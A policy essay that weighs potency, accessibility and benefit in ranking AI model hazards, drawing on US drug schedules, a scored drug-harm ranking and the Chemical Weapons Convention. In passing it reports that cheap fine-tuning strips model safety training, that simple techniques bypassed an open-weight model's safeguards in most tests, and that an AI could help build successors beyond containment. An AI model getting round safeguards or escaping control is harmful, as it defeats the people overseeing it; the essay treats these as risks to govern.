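# Classifying AI model hazard by potency and accessibility: what drug and chemical controls can teach

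## Danger, access and benefit as grounds for classification

Hazard classification sorts dangerous things into a few ordered classes, or hazard tiers, each with its own controls. Governments have long classified drugs and chemicals this way. A schedule is the legal list of substances in a tier. Legislators who draw up schedules consider how much harm a substance can do, how easily people can obtain it and what good it does, but they give these factors different weights.

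AI developers, researchers and legislators have begun to sort AI models along similar lines. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. These are open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and offer the model only through a service, where they can filter requests, watch for abuse and turn users away. These are guarded models. Open-weight models generally trail the best guarded ones from American companies, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, so anyone ranking the two kinds together has to compare models that differ in both capability and access.

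### Hazard and risk

A hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes near it. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is. A strong poison in a pharmacist's locked cabinet is a greater hazard than drain cleaner, a weaker poison sold from an open supermarket shelf. But the drain cleaner may well be the greater risk, because thousands of people carry it home and hardly anyone has a key to the cabinet.

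Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) uses a zoo animal to explain the difference between hazard and risk in *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*. Its assessors identify a hazard, describe the harm it can do, estimate exposure (how much contact people have with it) and only then characterise the risk. Linseed and bitter apricot kernels release hydrogen cyanide when chewed, but BfR expects no harm to people who follow the consumption instructions, because the quantities are small.

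BfR also warns that the two words have no standard definition. In the AI literature, for example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. A cyberattack fits that definition better than a model does. The toxicologist's usage suits classification better, because a tier has to be assigned to a thing rather than to an event or activity.

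### Potency

In pharmacology, potency is effect per dose. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in its glossary entry on *potency*, defines it in terms of the relation between the dose and the size of the resulting effect, so a highly potent substance can do harm at a very low dose. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises chemical terms, defines it in its own *potency* entry as the dose that produces an effect of a given intensity, compared with a standard reference. If 1 milligram of one painkiller works as well on a headache as 10 milligrams of another, it is ten times as potent. It may still be useless against severe pain, because potency does not measure how large the effect can get.

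An AI model has no dose, so potency is used more broadly here to mean the severity of the harm a model could enable without its safeguards. Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, together with the filters and monitoring around it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made roughly this kind of judgement in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the level its own safety rules label Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This judgement concerns how bad the outcome could be, which is closer to a drug's maximum effect than to how small a dose it takes to work.

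The words "with its safeguards absent" need defending, because not everyone measures guarded models that way. The fullest treatment is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They hold that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by its extractable capability, meaning what a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning (further training on new examples). For a guarded model, they accept a less demanding test of the system as the provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place.

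The gentler test is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to launch a service. On a common scale, however, it counts safeguards twice, because they lower both the model's potency score and its accessibility score. Measuring every model with its safeguards off avoids this. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them can be large, and Tse and colleagues point to evidence that it widens as models grow.

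### Accessibility

Accessibility is how many people can obtain and use a thing, what it costs them, how much skill they need, and what checks they face. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from availability. A developer makes a model available by releasing it, but to use it people also need the hardware, the technical skill, and a version that suits their purposes and works in a language they speak.

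Their figures from early 2025 show that a model with downloadable weights can be less accessible than one with closed weights. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, but running it at reduced numerical precision took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights to itself but supplied the machines to run it, so a person with a laptop and no training could use GPT-4 more easily. Even then, people could run open-weight models more cheaply by renting machines by the hour, or by using a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's outputs), which ran on a personal computer.

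Cost and skill limit who can misuse a large open-weight model, and Tse and colleagues concede that misuse at the frontier is mainly limited to well-resourced actors. But they also describe how, once a professional team strips the safeguards and publishes the altered version, ordinary users can download it without doing the difficult work themselves. An estimate of accessibility that counts only the people able to modify a model will therefore be too low.

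### Benefit

As a ground for classification, benefit means the legitimate use that people would lose if access narrowed, which is less than the total good a thing does. When the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected security teams in 2026, those teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That work happened despite the restriction, so the benefit lost was whatever the excluded defenders would have found.

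Other uses require having the model's weights. Some research into how models work internally needs direct access to the parameters, which a service does not give. Organisations with sensitive data can run an open-weight model on their own premises, and speakers of minority languages can adapt one to needs its developer did not address. Tse and colleagues also count competition between firms and a wider spread of power among countries as benefits. Benefits of this kind are hard to weigh against a possible cyberattack because there is no common unit for measuring both.

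How much weight benefit should carry is disputed. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but they leave out a condition. In the report, Bengio and colleagues make this claim about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and add that the judgement depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. The models hardest to classify are those that may be capable enough to be dangerous, so the claim may not apply to them.

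### Access as an input and as an output

Accessibility can be an input to a classification or an output of it. How available something already is can help determine its tier, and the tier can determine how available it may legally be.

In European chemicals law, access can be an input to classification. ChemSec, a non-profit that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, describes in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2025) an approach that regulates the most harmful chemicals based on their intrinsic hazard combined with the likelihood of exposure. In United States drug law, access is an output of classification. *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist*, an article in Cannabis Law Report, explains that a drug's schedule determines whether people may obtain it for medical use only or hardly at all.

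Toh and Jain apply the output approach to AI. They propose that access should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow. Simple teaching models would be open to everyone, including their weights. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with the weights withheld and every use recorded. Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to run the scheme instead of developers.

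Confusing the two roles leads to a circular argument. Suppose a regulator puts a dangerous model in a low tier because few people can reach it. If the low tier carries light controls, the developer can then open the model to everyone, which removes the justification for the tier. Limited access reduces the danger only as long as the rules keep access limited. The output approach works on unreleased models but does little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded, since no one can recall published weights.

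Tse and colleagues treat access as both an input to classification and a result of it. They set the danger threshold partly by asking who could realistically exploit a model, from ordinary users to teams with a developer's resources. The resulting judgement then determines how widely the developer may release the model.

### Four steps of access to AI models

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range from closed to open models into six levels, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. Four levels are enough for ranking hazards. Much of the extra detail in the longer scales concerns whether users reach a model through an app or through their own code, and whether the developer also publishes the training data.

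1. Internal use only. The developer's own staff use the model and nobody else does. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), treats internal deployment as a stage of its own, between research in sealed test environments and release to outsiders. Exposure is low at this step but it isn't zero, because thieves could copy the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

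2. Vetted users. The developer picks the organisations that may use the model and keeps the weights. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to security teams belongs here.

3. Public service with safeguards. Anyone who meets the terms can use the model, and the developer can limit the rate of use, investigate abuse, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. The guard can leak. Some services let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its refusals.

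4. Downloadable weights. Anyone can take a copy, and the developer has no further control over it. Hosting sites can delete the files, which hinders casual wrongdoers but not someone who has already saved them.

The steps are not entirely distinct. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting only credentialed researchers download the weights of models that are dangerous but scientifically valuable. Once these vetted users had the weights, the developer could no longer supervise what they did with them. A model can also move along the scale. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more broadly as a service, and finally published the full weights.

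### The ranking question

A hazard classification has to settle whether a moderately capable model that anyone can download ranks above or below a more capable one behind safeguards. This question became pressing in 2026 with GLM-5.3. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Five months after Anthropic announced that model, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's guarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, so an outsider might discount the comparison. Whatever the exact percentages, a skilled user can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing.

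Tse and colleagues give a reason to rank the downloadable model higher than its capability alone would suggest. They argue that an open-weight model crosses a given danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a guarded one, because its release reaches every sort of user at once and the developer cannot choose among them. One of the two organisations behind this argument publishes open-weight models itself, so the argument does not come only from rivals of open-weight developers. They do not say how much lower the level of capability should be.

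The LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues instead that the main danger is AI that helps to build increasingly powerful successors until nobody can contain it. It contends that current open-weight models are not capable enough to start that process, and that groups outside the leading laboratories lack the computing power for it. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, but the argument draws a useful distinction between misuse and loss of control, which a single ranking can hide. Misuse by outsiders grows with the number of people who can reach a model, whereas a model can escape its developer's control without any outside users, so even restricting it to internal use offers limited protection. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of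 substantial evidence that it does so.

A single ranking still requires a rule for combining separate judgements of potency, accessibility and benefit into one tier. The choice of rule can determine the ranking before anyone examines a model. Toh and Jain assign a system the highest tier that any one of their criteria indicates. A frontier model behind safeguards is therefore in their top tier, and a less capable downloadable model can at most match it, if being able to remove its safeguards raises it a tier. A rule that multiplied severity by the number of people with access could easily rank the downloadable model first.

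The ranking also depends on what is already available. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. It is small for a downloadable model that only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere, and larger for one that makes a guarded ability openly available for the first time. Hedlin reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. With a lag that short, open models may match a guarded model's potency within a year of its launch. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each release is judged only against the one before it, a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable at the time, can add up to a large one.

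## United States drug schedules and a scored ranking of drug harms

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the main federal drug law in the United States, sorts drugs into five schedules. Officials must consider a long list of factors, but a drug's schedule depends on three short findings rather than a formula, and the finding about medical use often matters more than the findings about danger. In 2010, three British researchers scored 20 drugs on harm alone and added up the points. Alcohol, which the Act excludes, ranked as the most harmful.

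### Eight factors and five schedules

Congress gave the power to schedule drugs to the Attorney General, who delegates most of it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency within the Justice Department. Section 811(c) of the United States Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024) lists eight factors that the agency must consider:

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
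2. the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect;
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. its history and current pattern of abuse;
5. how widespread, lasting and significant the abuse is;
6. any risk to public health;
7. how far it causes psychological or physical dependence;
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on the schedules.

The factors do not include a drug's benefits. They also carry no weights, and Congress did not explain how to trade off a bad result on one against a good result on another. Pharmacological potency enters only through the second factor. Accessibility enters through the fourth and fifth, because the amount of abuse depends partly on how easily people can get the drug.

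It appears at the next step. Under section 812(b), an ordinary scheduling decision requires three findings, and these differ from schedule to schedule.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | May lead to severe dependence | Fentanyl, cocaine, methadone |
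| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Phenobarbital |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Cough medicines with a little codeine |

The lower schedules have no fixed thresholds. A drug belongs in Schedule IV because people are less likely to abuse it than the drugs in Schedule III, so officials classify a drug by comparing it with those already on the lists.

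The Controlled Substances Act does not define "potential for abuse". The DEA relies on a 1970 House of Representatives report that suggests several signs of it: people take enough of the drug to endanger themselves or others, people divert it from legitimate channels, people take it without medical advice, or a new drug acts like one already known to be abused. Most of these signs concern what people do with a drug once they can get it. A drug's potential for abuse therefore partly reflects its accessibility, although the term sounds like it describes a property of the molecule.

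The same molecule can also fall into different schedules depending on its preparation. Congress's original lists put mixtures with up to 200 milligrams of codeine per 100 millilitres, plus other active ingredients, in Schedule V, and certain mixtures with up to 1.8 grams in Schedule III. They put injectable liquid methamphetamine in Schedule II and other forms of the drug in Schedule III. Someone would have to drink a lot of weak cough syrup to get the codeine in a few tablets, and Congress treated that difficulty as a reason for lighter control.

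### What each schedule triggers

Access is mainly an output of this system, and the controls go well beyond who may take a drug. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), an overview written for Congress, describes a closed chain in which every manufacturer, distributor, pharmacy and prescribing doctor must register with the DEA. Patients are exempt. The main differences between the tiers are these:

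| Control | Schedule I | Schedule II | Schedules III and IV | Schedule V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Federally approved research only | Medicine and research | Medicine and research | Medicine and research |
| Prescription | Not available | Needed, with no refills | Needed, with up to five refills in six months | Not needed under the Act, but the purpose must be medical |
| Sales between registered firms | Written order form, with a copy to the DEA | Written order form, with a copy to the DEA | Ordinary records | Ordinary records |
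| National production quota | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Storage by manufacturers and distributors | Safe, steel cabinet or vault | Safe, steel cabinet or vault | Lighter security rules | Lighter security rules |

The largest difference in control is between Schedule I and Schedule II, because Schedule I drugs have no medical supply. Schedules II through V regulate the medical supply with varying strictness. That supply is large. The DEA estimated in 2010 that controlled drugs made up 10% to 11% of all American prescriptions.

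Criminal penalties follow the schedules less closely. Selling large quantities of heroin or LSD, which are in Schedule I, carries 10 years to life in prison, but so does selling large quantities of cocaine or methamphetamine, which are in Schedule II. Congress set many of these sentences drug by drug, so moving a drug to a less restrictive schedule does not always change the sentence for selling it.

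### The health department and the DEA

The Act divides scheduling decisions between the DEA and the Department of Health and Human Services. Before the DEA starts to schedule a drug, it must ask the department for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepares. The department assesses factors 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, along with any scientific questions within the other three, and recommends a schedule. Its scientific and medical findings bind the DEA, and if it recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the DEA may not control it.

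The DEA then weighs the remaining evidence, makes the three findings and proposes a rule. The public can comment on the proposal, and interested parties can have a hearing. In a 2023 letter to a member of Congress, the agency said it had the final authority over scheduling. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, Marks (2025) argues that the division has collapsed since 1970 and that law enforcement officials have taken over powers Congress meant for public health experts.

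This route is slow. Plaintiffs in a 2019 court case showed that petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average, a pace that would be hopeless for AI models. There are three faster ones:

- Congress can put a drug in any schedule by passing a law, with no findings at all.
- Where a drug treaty requires control, the Attorney General can choose the schedule that seems most appropriate, again without the usual findings.
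- In an emergency, the DEA can put an unlisted drug in Schedule I after 30 days' notice, looking only at factors 4, 5 and 6. The order lasts two years, with one more if a permanent rule is under way, and the Act bars courts from reviewing it.

The emergency power is a sensible way to act when evidence is missing. It relies on factors 4 to 6, which concern abuse and harm that officials can already observe, whereas pharmacology and dependence take years to study. But the DEA cannot use it to move a drug to a less restrictive schedule.

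### Medical use as a gate

Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use, so a drug without one cannot be placed in any of them, however mild it is. Read literally, the Controlled Substances Act has no schedule for a drug with no accepted medical use and only a moderate potential for abuse, because Schedule I requires a high potential. The DEA has dealt with this gap by treating Schedule I as the only schedule for abused drugs without an accepted medical use, and it gave that reason in 2016 when it refused to reclassify cannabis. The schedules therefore separate drugs by degree of danger only if they have an accepted medical use.

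In 1970 Congress put cannabis in Schedule I, the most restrictive schedule, and fentanyl in Schedule II, because doctors used fentanyl to treat pain and cannabis had no accepted medical use. Yet fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is about 100 times as potent as morphine. Anaesthetists measure it in micrograms, and about two milligrams can kill someone with no tolerance to opioids. People take THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, in milligrams, and deaths from cannabis poisoning alone are extremely rare. Cocaine is in Schedule II too, because it also has an accepted medical use.

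There is a reasonable argument for considering whether a drug has a legitimate use when scheduling it. If it has none, banning it does little damage, so even a modest harm can justify the ban. But banning a dangerous drug that surgeons need would hurt patients. On this view, the schedules rank how much control is justified after weighing the harm that control itself would do, and it is a mistake to read them as a hazard scale.

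The argument assumes that "no accepted medical use" means there is little benefit to lose, but it can also mean that nobody has done the trials. Schedule I makes those trials harder because researchers need a special registration, so a drug can remain in Schedule I partly because it is already there. Congress eased this problem in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), scientists with certain federal funding or FDA permission can now notify the DEA of a Schedule I study and begin within 30 days if they already hold a suitable registration. If they don't, the DEA has 45 days to grant one or start proceedings to refuse it.

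The Controlled Substances Act does not define accepted medical use, so whether a drug meets that standard depends on who interprets it. *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) describes a significant divide within the federal government over how to read the term. For decades the DEA used a strict five-part test that required a known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled trials of efficacy, acceptance by qualified experts and widely available scientific evidence. A plant whose chemistry varies from one crop to the next has trouble meeting even the first requirement.

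In 2023 the health department assessed cannabis with a more lenient test, which required that licensed practitioners have widespread experience of using the drug medically under state programmes and that credible science support at least one such use. It found that cannabis met both conditions. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2024 that the DEA's test was too narrow and that the health department's was enough. Much of the case for rescheduling cannabis therefore rested on the change of test rather than on new evidence that the drug was less harmful.

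### Cannabis in two schedules at once

In May 2024 the Justice Department proposed moving all cannabis (the Act calls it "marihuana") to Schedule III. The hearing planned for January 2025 never took place. On 23 April 2026 the department moved some cannabis to Schedule III and ordered a new hearing on the rest (Justice Department, 2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) reports that Schedule III now includes cannabis under a state medical licence and FDA-approved medicines that contain THC from the cannabis plant. Unlicensed cannabis stays in Schedule I, as does synthetic THC that officials have not already moved to another schedule. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche did not have to make the ordinary findings because he used the treaty route, but he wrote that his choice of schedule closely followed the health department's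 evaluation.

Two identical jars of cannabis can now be in different schedules if only one came through a licensed supplier. Access therefore helps determine the schedule, and the schedule also determines access. The lower schedule applies only while the cannabis stays under licence, so the arrangement is not circular. A scheme for AI could likewise give a model with protected weights a lower tier that lapses if the developer publishes the weights or thieves leak them.

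Congress had already approved something similar for gamma hydroxybutyric acid (GHB), a depressant that people have used to commit sexual assaults and doctors use to treat narcolepsy. A 2000 law put illicit GHB in Schedule I and let approved medicines containing it go in the schedule the health department recommended, which was Schedule III.

The April order gave licensed cannabis businesses a faster route to DEA registration and freed them from a tax rule that stops firms trafficking in Schedule I or II drugs from deducting ordinary expenses. Patients can use a state medical certificate in place of a prescription. The DEA still sets production quotas for cannabis, because a treaty requires them, and Congress's mandatory minimum sentences for large quantities still apply. Recreational sales remain a federal crime, and would remain one even if all cannabis moved to Schedule III.

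The DEA began approving more than 900 medical dispensaries at the end of October (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*). Some cannabis companies sued over the new rules, and Angell reported in late November that the agency was contesting the suits (2026, *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules*). Jackson argues in an opinion piece that the rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug, but that cannabis isn't one (2026, *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*).

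The hearing on the remaining cannabis opened on 29 June, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page (2026) has transcripts for 11 days. NORML, which campaigns for legal cannabis, reports in *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) that the only outside participants the agency allowed were opponents of the change. The government's closing brief asked the judge, Derek Julius, to recommend Schedule III quickly. That brief mentions the DEA's own pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cites the same witness 25 times, according to Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026).

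Opponents then tried to reopen the hearing after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the written policies for scheduling drugs. Julius refused in October but admitted the auditors' report and allowed more briefs. Angell (2026), in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, reported on 6 November that the briefs were in and a decision was pending. Julius can only make a recommendation, so the DEA would still have to issue the final rule. As of early December 2026, licensed medical cannabis is in Schedule III, and most other cannabis remains in Schedule I, which is stricter than the schedule fentanyl is in.

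### Variants of a scheduled drug

Chemists can get around a list of named drugs by slightly changing a listed molecule and selling the result. In 1986, Congress responded with a law that treats these analogues as Schedule I drugs if they are meant for human consumption, even though no official has listed them.

To count as an analogue, a substance must resemble a Schedule I or II drug. The Congressional Research Service describes this as having either a substantially similar chemical structure or an effect on the nervous system that is substantially similar or greater. Most federal courts that have decided the point require both, though the effect can be real or only what the seller claims or intends. Sellers used to label such products as unfit for human consumption. Under current law, that label is not enough by itself to show that a substance wasn't meant for human consumption, and a court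 can also consider how the seller marketed it and whether its price makes sense for its supposed use.

An analogue of fentanyl is subject to Schedule I rules, which are stricter than the Schedule II rules for fentanyl itself, because fentanyl has an accepted medical use and the analogue, which the FDA has not approved, does not. The law treats a new variant as being as dangerous as the original drug without assuming that it has the same benefits.

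The analogue rule's weakness is that prosecutors have to prove similarity case by case. In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to put a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The agency defined the class by specific changes to the fentanyl molecule, so a chemist can tell whether a new compound belongs without knowing its effects. Congress extended the order several times, then made the scheduling permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025).

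The class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. The DEA did not schedule the class permanently itself, apparently because it could not make the required findings about abuse and dependence for compounds that no one had studied. Congress could schedule the class without those findings.

Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service object that the definition is both too broad and too narrow. They worry that it may cover harmless compounds. This is realistic, because in 1985 federal officials put two relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, under temporary control, and the DEA later judged them essentially inactive. The definition also misses dangerous opioids with a different structure, so in 2022 the DEA had to schedule seven nitazenes, a separate family of synthetic opioids, by name.

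Members of Congress have proposed ways to reduce both errors. A 2019 bill would have defined a class of drugs by their effect, which was activating the body's main opioid receptor. Other bills would have created a quick way to release compounds from control if they turned out to be harmless, but the 2025 law includes no such process. Structure is easy to check but can be a misleading guide to a drug's effect, which is what matters and takes longer to establish. A fine-tuned AI model raises the same difficulty because it can be almost identical in structure to its parent but respond very differently to a request for help with an attack.

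### Scoring 20 drugs on 16 harms

The American schedules don't measure how much worse one drug is than another. David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips tried to measure this in *Drug harms in the UK*, published in *The Lancet* in 2010. Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist, had chaired the British government's drug advisory council until a minister dismissed him in 2009 after a public disagreement about drug policy. Phillips specialized in decision analysis, the study of how to choose when aims conflict.

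At a one-day workshop, a group of experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death, physical damage, dependence and lost relationships. The other seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime, family troubles and economic cost. On each criterion, the most harmful drug got 100 points and the group scored the others in proportion, so a drug with 50 points was meant to be half as harmful.

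A score of 100 for environmental damage isn't comparable with a score of 100 for deaths, so the experts also had to weight the criteria. They asked how large the difference was between the least and most harmful drug on each criterion, and how much they cared about that difference. A drug's overall score is then a weighted average:

overall harm = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 16 × score 16)

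The experts gave about 46% of the total weight to the nine criteria for harm to users and about 54% to the seven for harm to others. Economic cost received the largest single weight, nearly 13%.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

Tobacco scored 26 overall and cannabis 20. The scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' classes in British law. Nutt and colleagues did not expect a close match, since British law does not classify drugs on harm alone.

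### Why alcohol came first

Alcohol ranked first overall because of its score for harm to others, which was more than twice heroin's. It scored below heroin, crack and methamphetamine on harm to users.

Wide use accounts for much of this. Several criteria for harm to others, especially economic cost, concern the damage a drug does to the whole country. Most British adults drink, while heroin users number in the hundreds of thousands. Suppose, with invented figures, that one drug does 1 unit of harm for each of its 30 million users and another does 50 units for each of its 300,000. The first drug does 30 million units of total harm and the second 15 million, although the first is much safer for an individual to use.

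The experts' weights matter as well. Alcohol earned 26 of the 46 points available for harm to users and 46 of the 54 for harm to others, or about 57% and 85%. Crack earned about 80% and 31%. If *w* is the share of the total weight given to harm to users, the two drugs tie when

0.57*w* + 0.85(1 − *w*) = 0.80*w* + 0.31(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* of about 0.7. Crack would take first place if harm to users counted for more than about 70% of the total instead of 46%. Alcohol's lead is therefore fairly sturdy, but it is not a scientific fact independent of values. A doctor advising one patient might reasonably put nearly all the weight on harm to users, and then crack would be worse.

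*The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) shows more clearly that potency can place fentanyl near the top of a ranking while widespread use places a much weaker drug above it. The study used the same general method as the British one but added fentanyls. Fentanyls ranked as the most harmful drugs to users, but alcohol again ranked first overall. When a further analysis took account of how many Australians used each drug, cigarettes rose to second place and cannabis overtook heroin.

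Nutt and colleagues acknowledged that availability and legal status affect many of the harms they scored, and that their results might not hold in countries with different laws. This makes the overall score hard to use as a guide to scheduling. Alcohol scores high partly because shops sell it freely, while heroin's score reflects its harms under prohibition. If a government legalised heroin because it scored below alcohol, the old score would soon no longer apply. The study also left out benefits, including the pleasure of drinking and the jobs and taxes the alcohol trade provides.

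### Objections to a single ranking

Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson criticized the whole approach in a 2011 article in *Addiction*, "Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness: false promise from false premises". They argued that one number cannot represent the harm of a drug. Harm to each user is different from harm to a whole society, and experts who combine them into one score make a value judgment that the score hides.

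They also argued that even a correct ranking would not settle how to schedule drugs, because a government also needs to know what the controls would change. Banning a very harmful drug that is already entrenched might mostly create a black market, whereas a ban might keep a new drug rare even if it is less harmful. Alcohol ranked first in 2010, but that does not show that bringing back Prohibition in the United States would reduce harm.

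Nutt's reply in the same journal, *Let not the best be the enemy of the good*, defended the ranking as an improvement on existing practice despite its imperfections. This has some force against anyone who prefers the status quo, because a law with five schedules or three classes already ranks drugs on a single scale, usually without stating its weights. The British study published its criteria and weights, so a critic can change a weight and see which drugs move, as with the 70% threshold for crack.

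The reply is weaker against the point about controls. A government cannot learn what a ban would achieve from disclosed scoring weights or from rescoring the drugs. The scores can, however, separate harm to users from harm to others, which the American schedules do not. Anyone ranking AI models would likewise want to score potency and accessibility separately before deciding whether to combine them.

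## The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty with 193 member states that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997 and is implemented by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An annex sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them, into three schedules. As in American drug law, a chemical's schedule depends on both its danger and its legitimate use. The American test for legitimate use is whether a drug has any accepted medical use, whereas the treaty's guidelines take into account the scale of a chemical's industrial production.

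The schedules determine what countries must report and which sites inspectors visit. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even if it is on no schedule.

### The guidelines for each schedule

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains the criteria that member states must take into account when they consider adding a chemical:

| Schedule | Closeness to a weapon | Peaceful use |
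|---|---|---|
| 1 | A past chemical weapon; or a high risk because it closely resembles a Schedule 1 chemical, is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or is the last precursor before one | Little or none |
| 2 | A significant risk because of its toxicity, or an important precursor | Not made in large commercial quantities |
| 3 | A past chemical weapon; or a risk because of its toxicity or its importance in making chemicals on the other schedules | May be made in large commercial quantities |

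The wording on toxicity weakens from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. A Schedule 1 chemical has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon. For Schedule 2 the word is "could", and for Schedule 3 it is "might". The guidelines set no numerical threshold for toxicity or for large commercial quantities, and they don't weight the criteria. Member states have to use their judgement, much as American officials do when they apply the eight factors for drugs.

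The guidelines for both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3 include past use as a weapon, so that criterion can't separate them. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use, is in Schedule 1, while phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers of plastics and pesticides need it in bulk.

Governments describe the schedules in slightly different ways. In its 2016 guidance for companies, the UK government calls them "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare". The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that the schedules reflect a chemical's possible usefulness in developing weapons, but its descriptions of them rely heavily on how much industry uses the chemicals.

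### Ceilings, declarations and inspections

The rules for Schedule 1 come close to a ban. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* allows a country to have these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. A country may never hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined for these purposes, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in a year.

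Most production of Schedule 1 chemicals must take place at a single small facility that the government approves. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and approved research, medical and pharmaceutical sites may make up to 10 kilograms each. Countries must give the OPCW 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, except for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a natural toxin.

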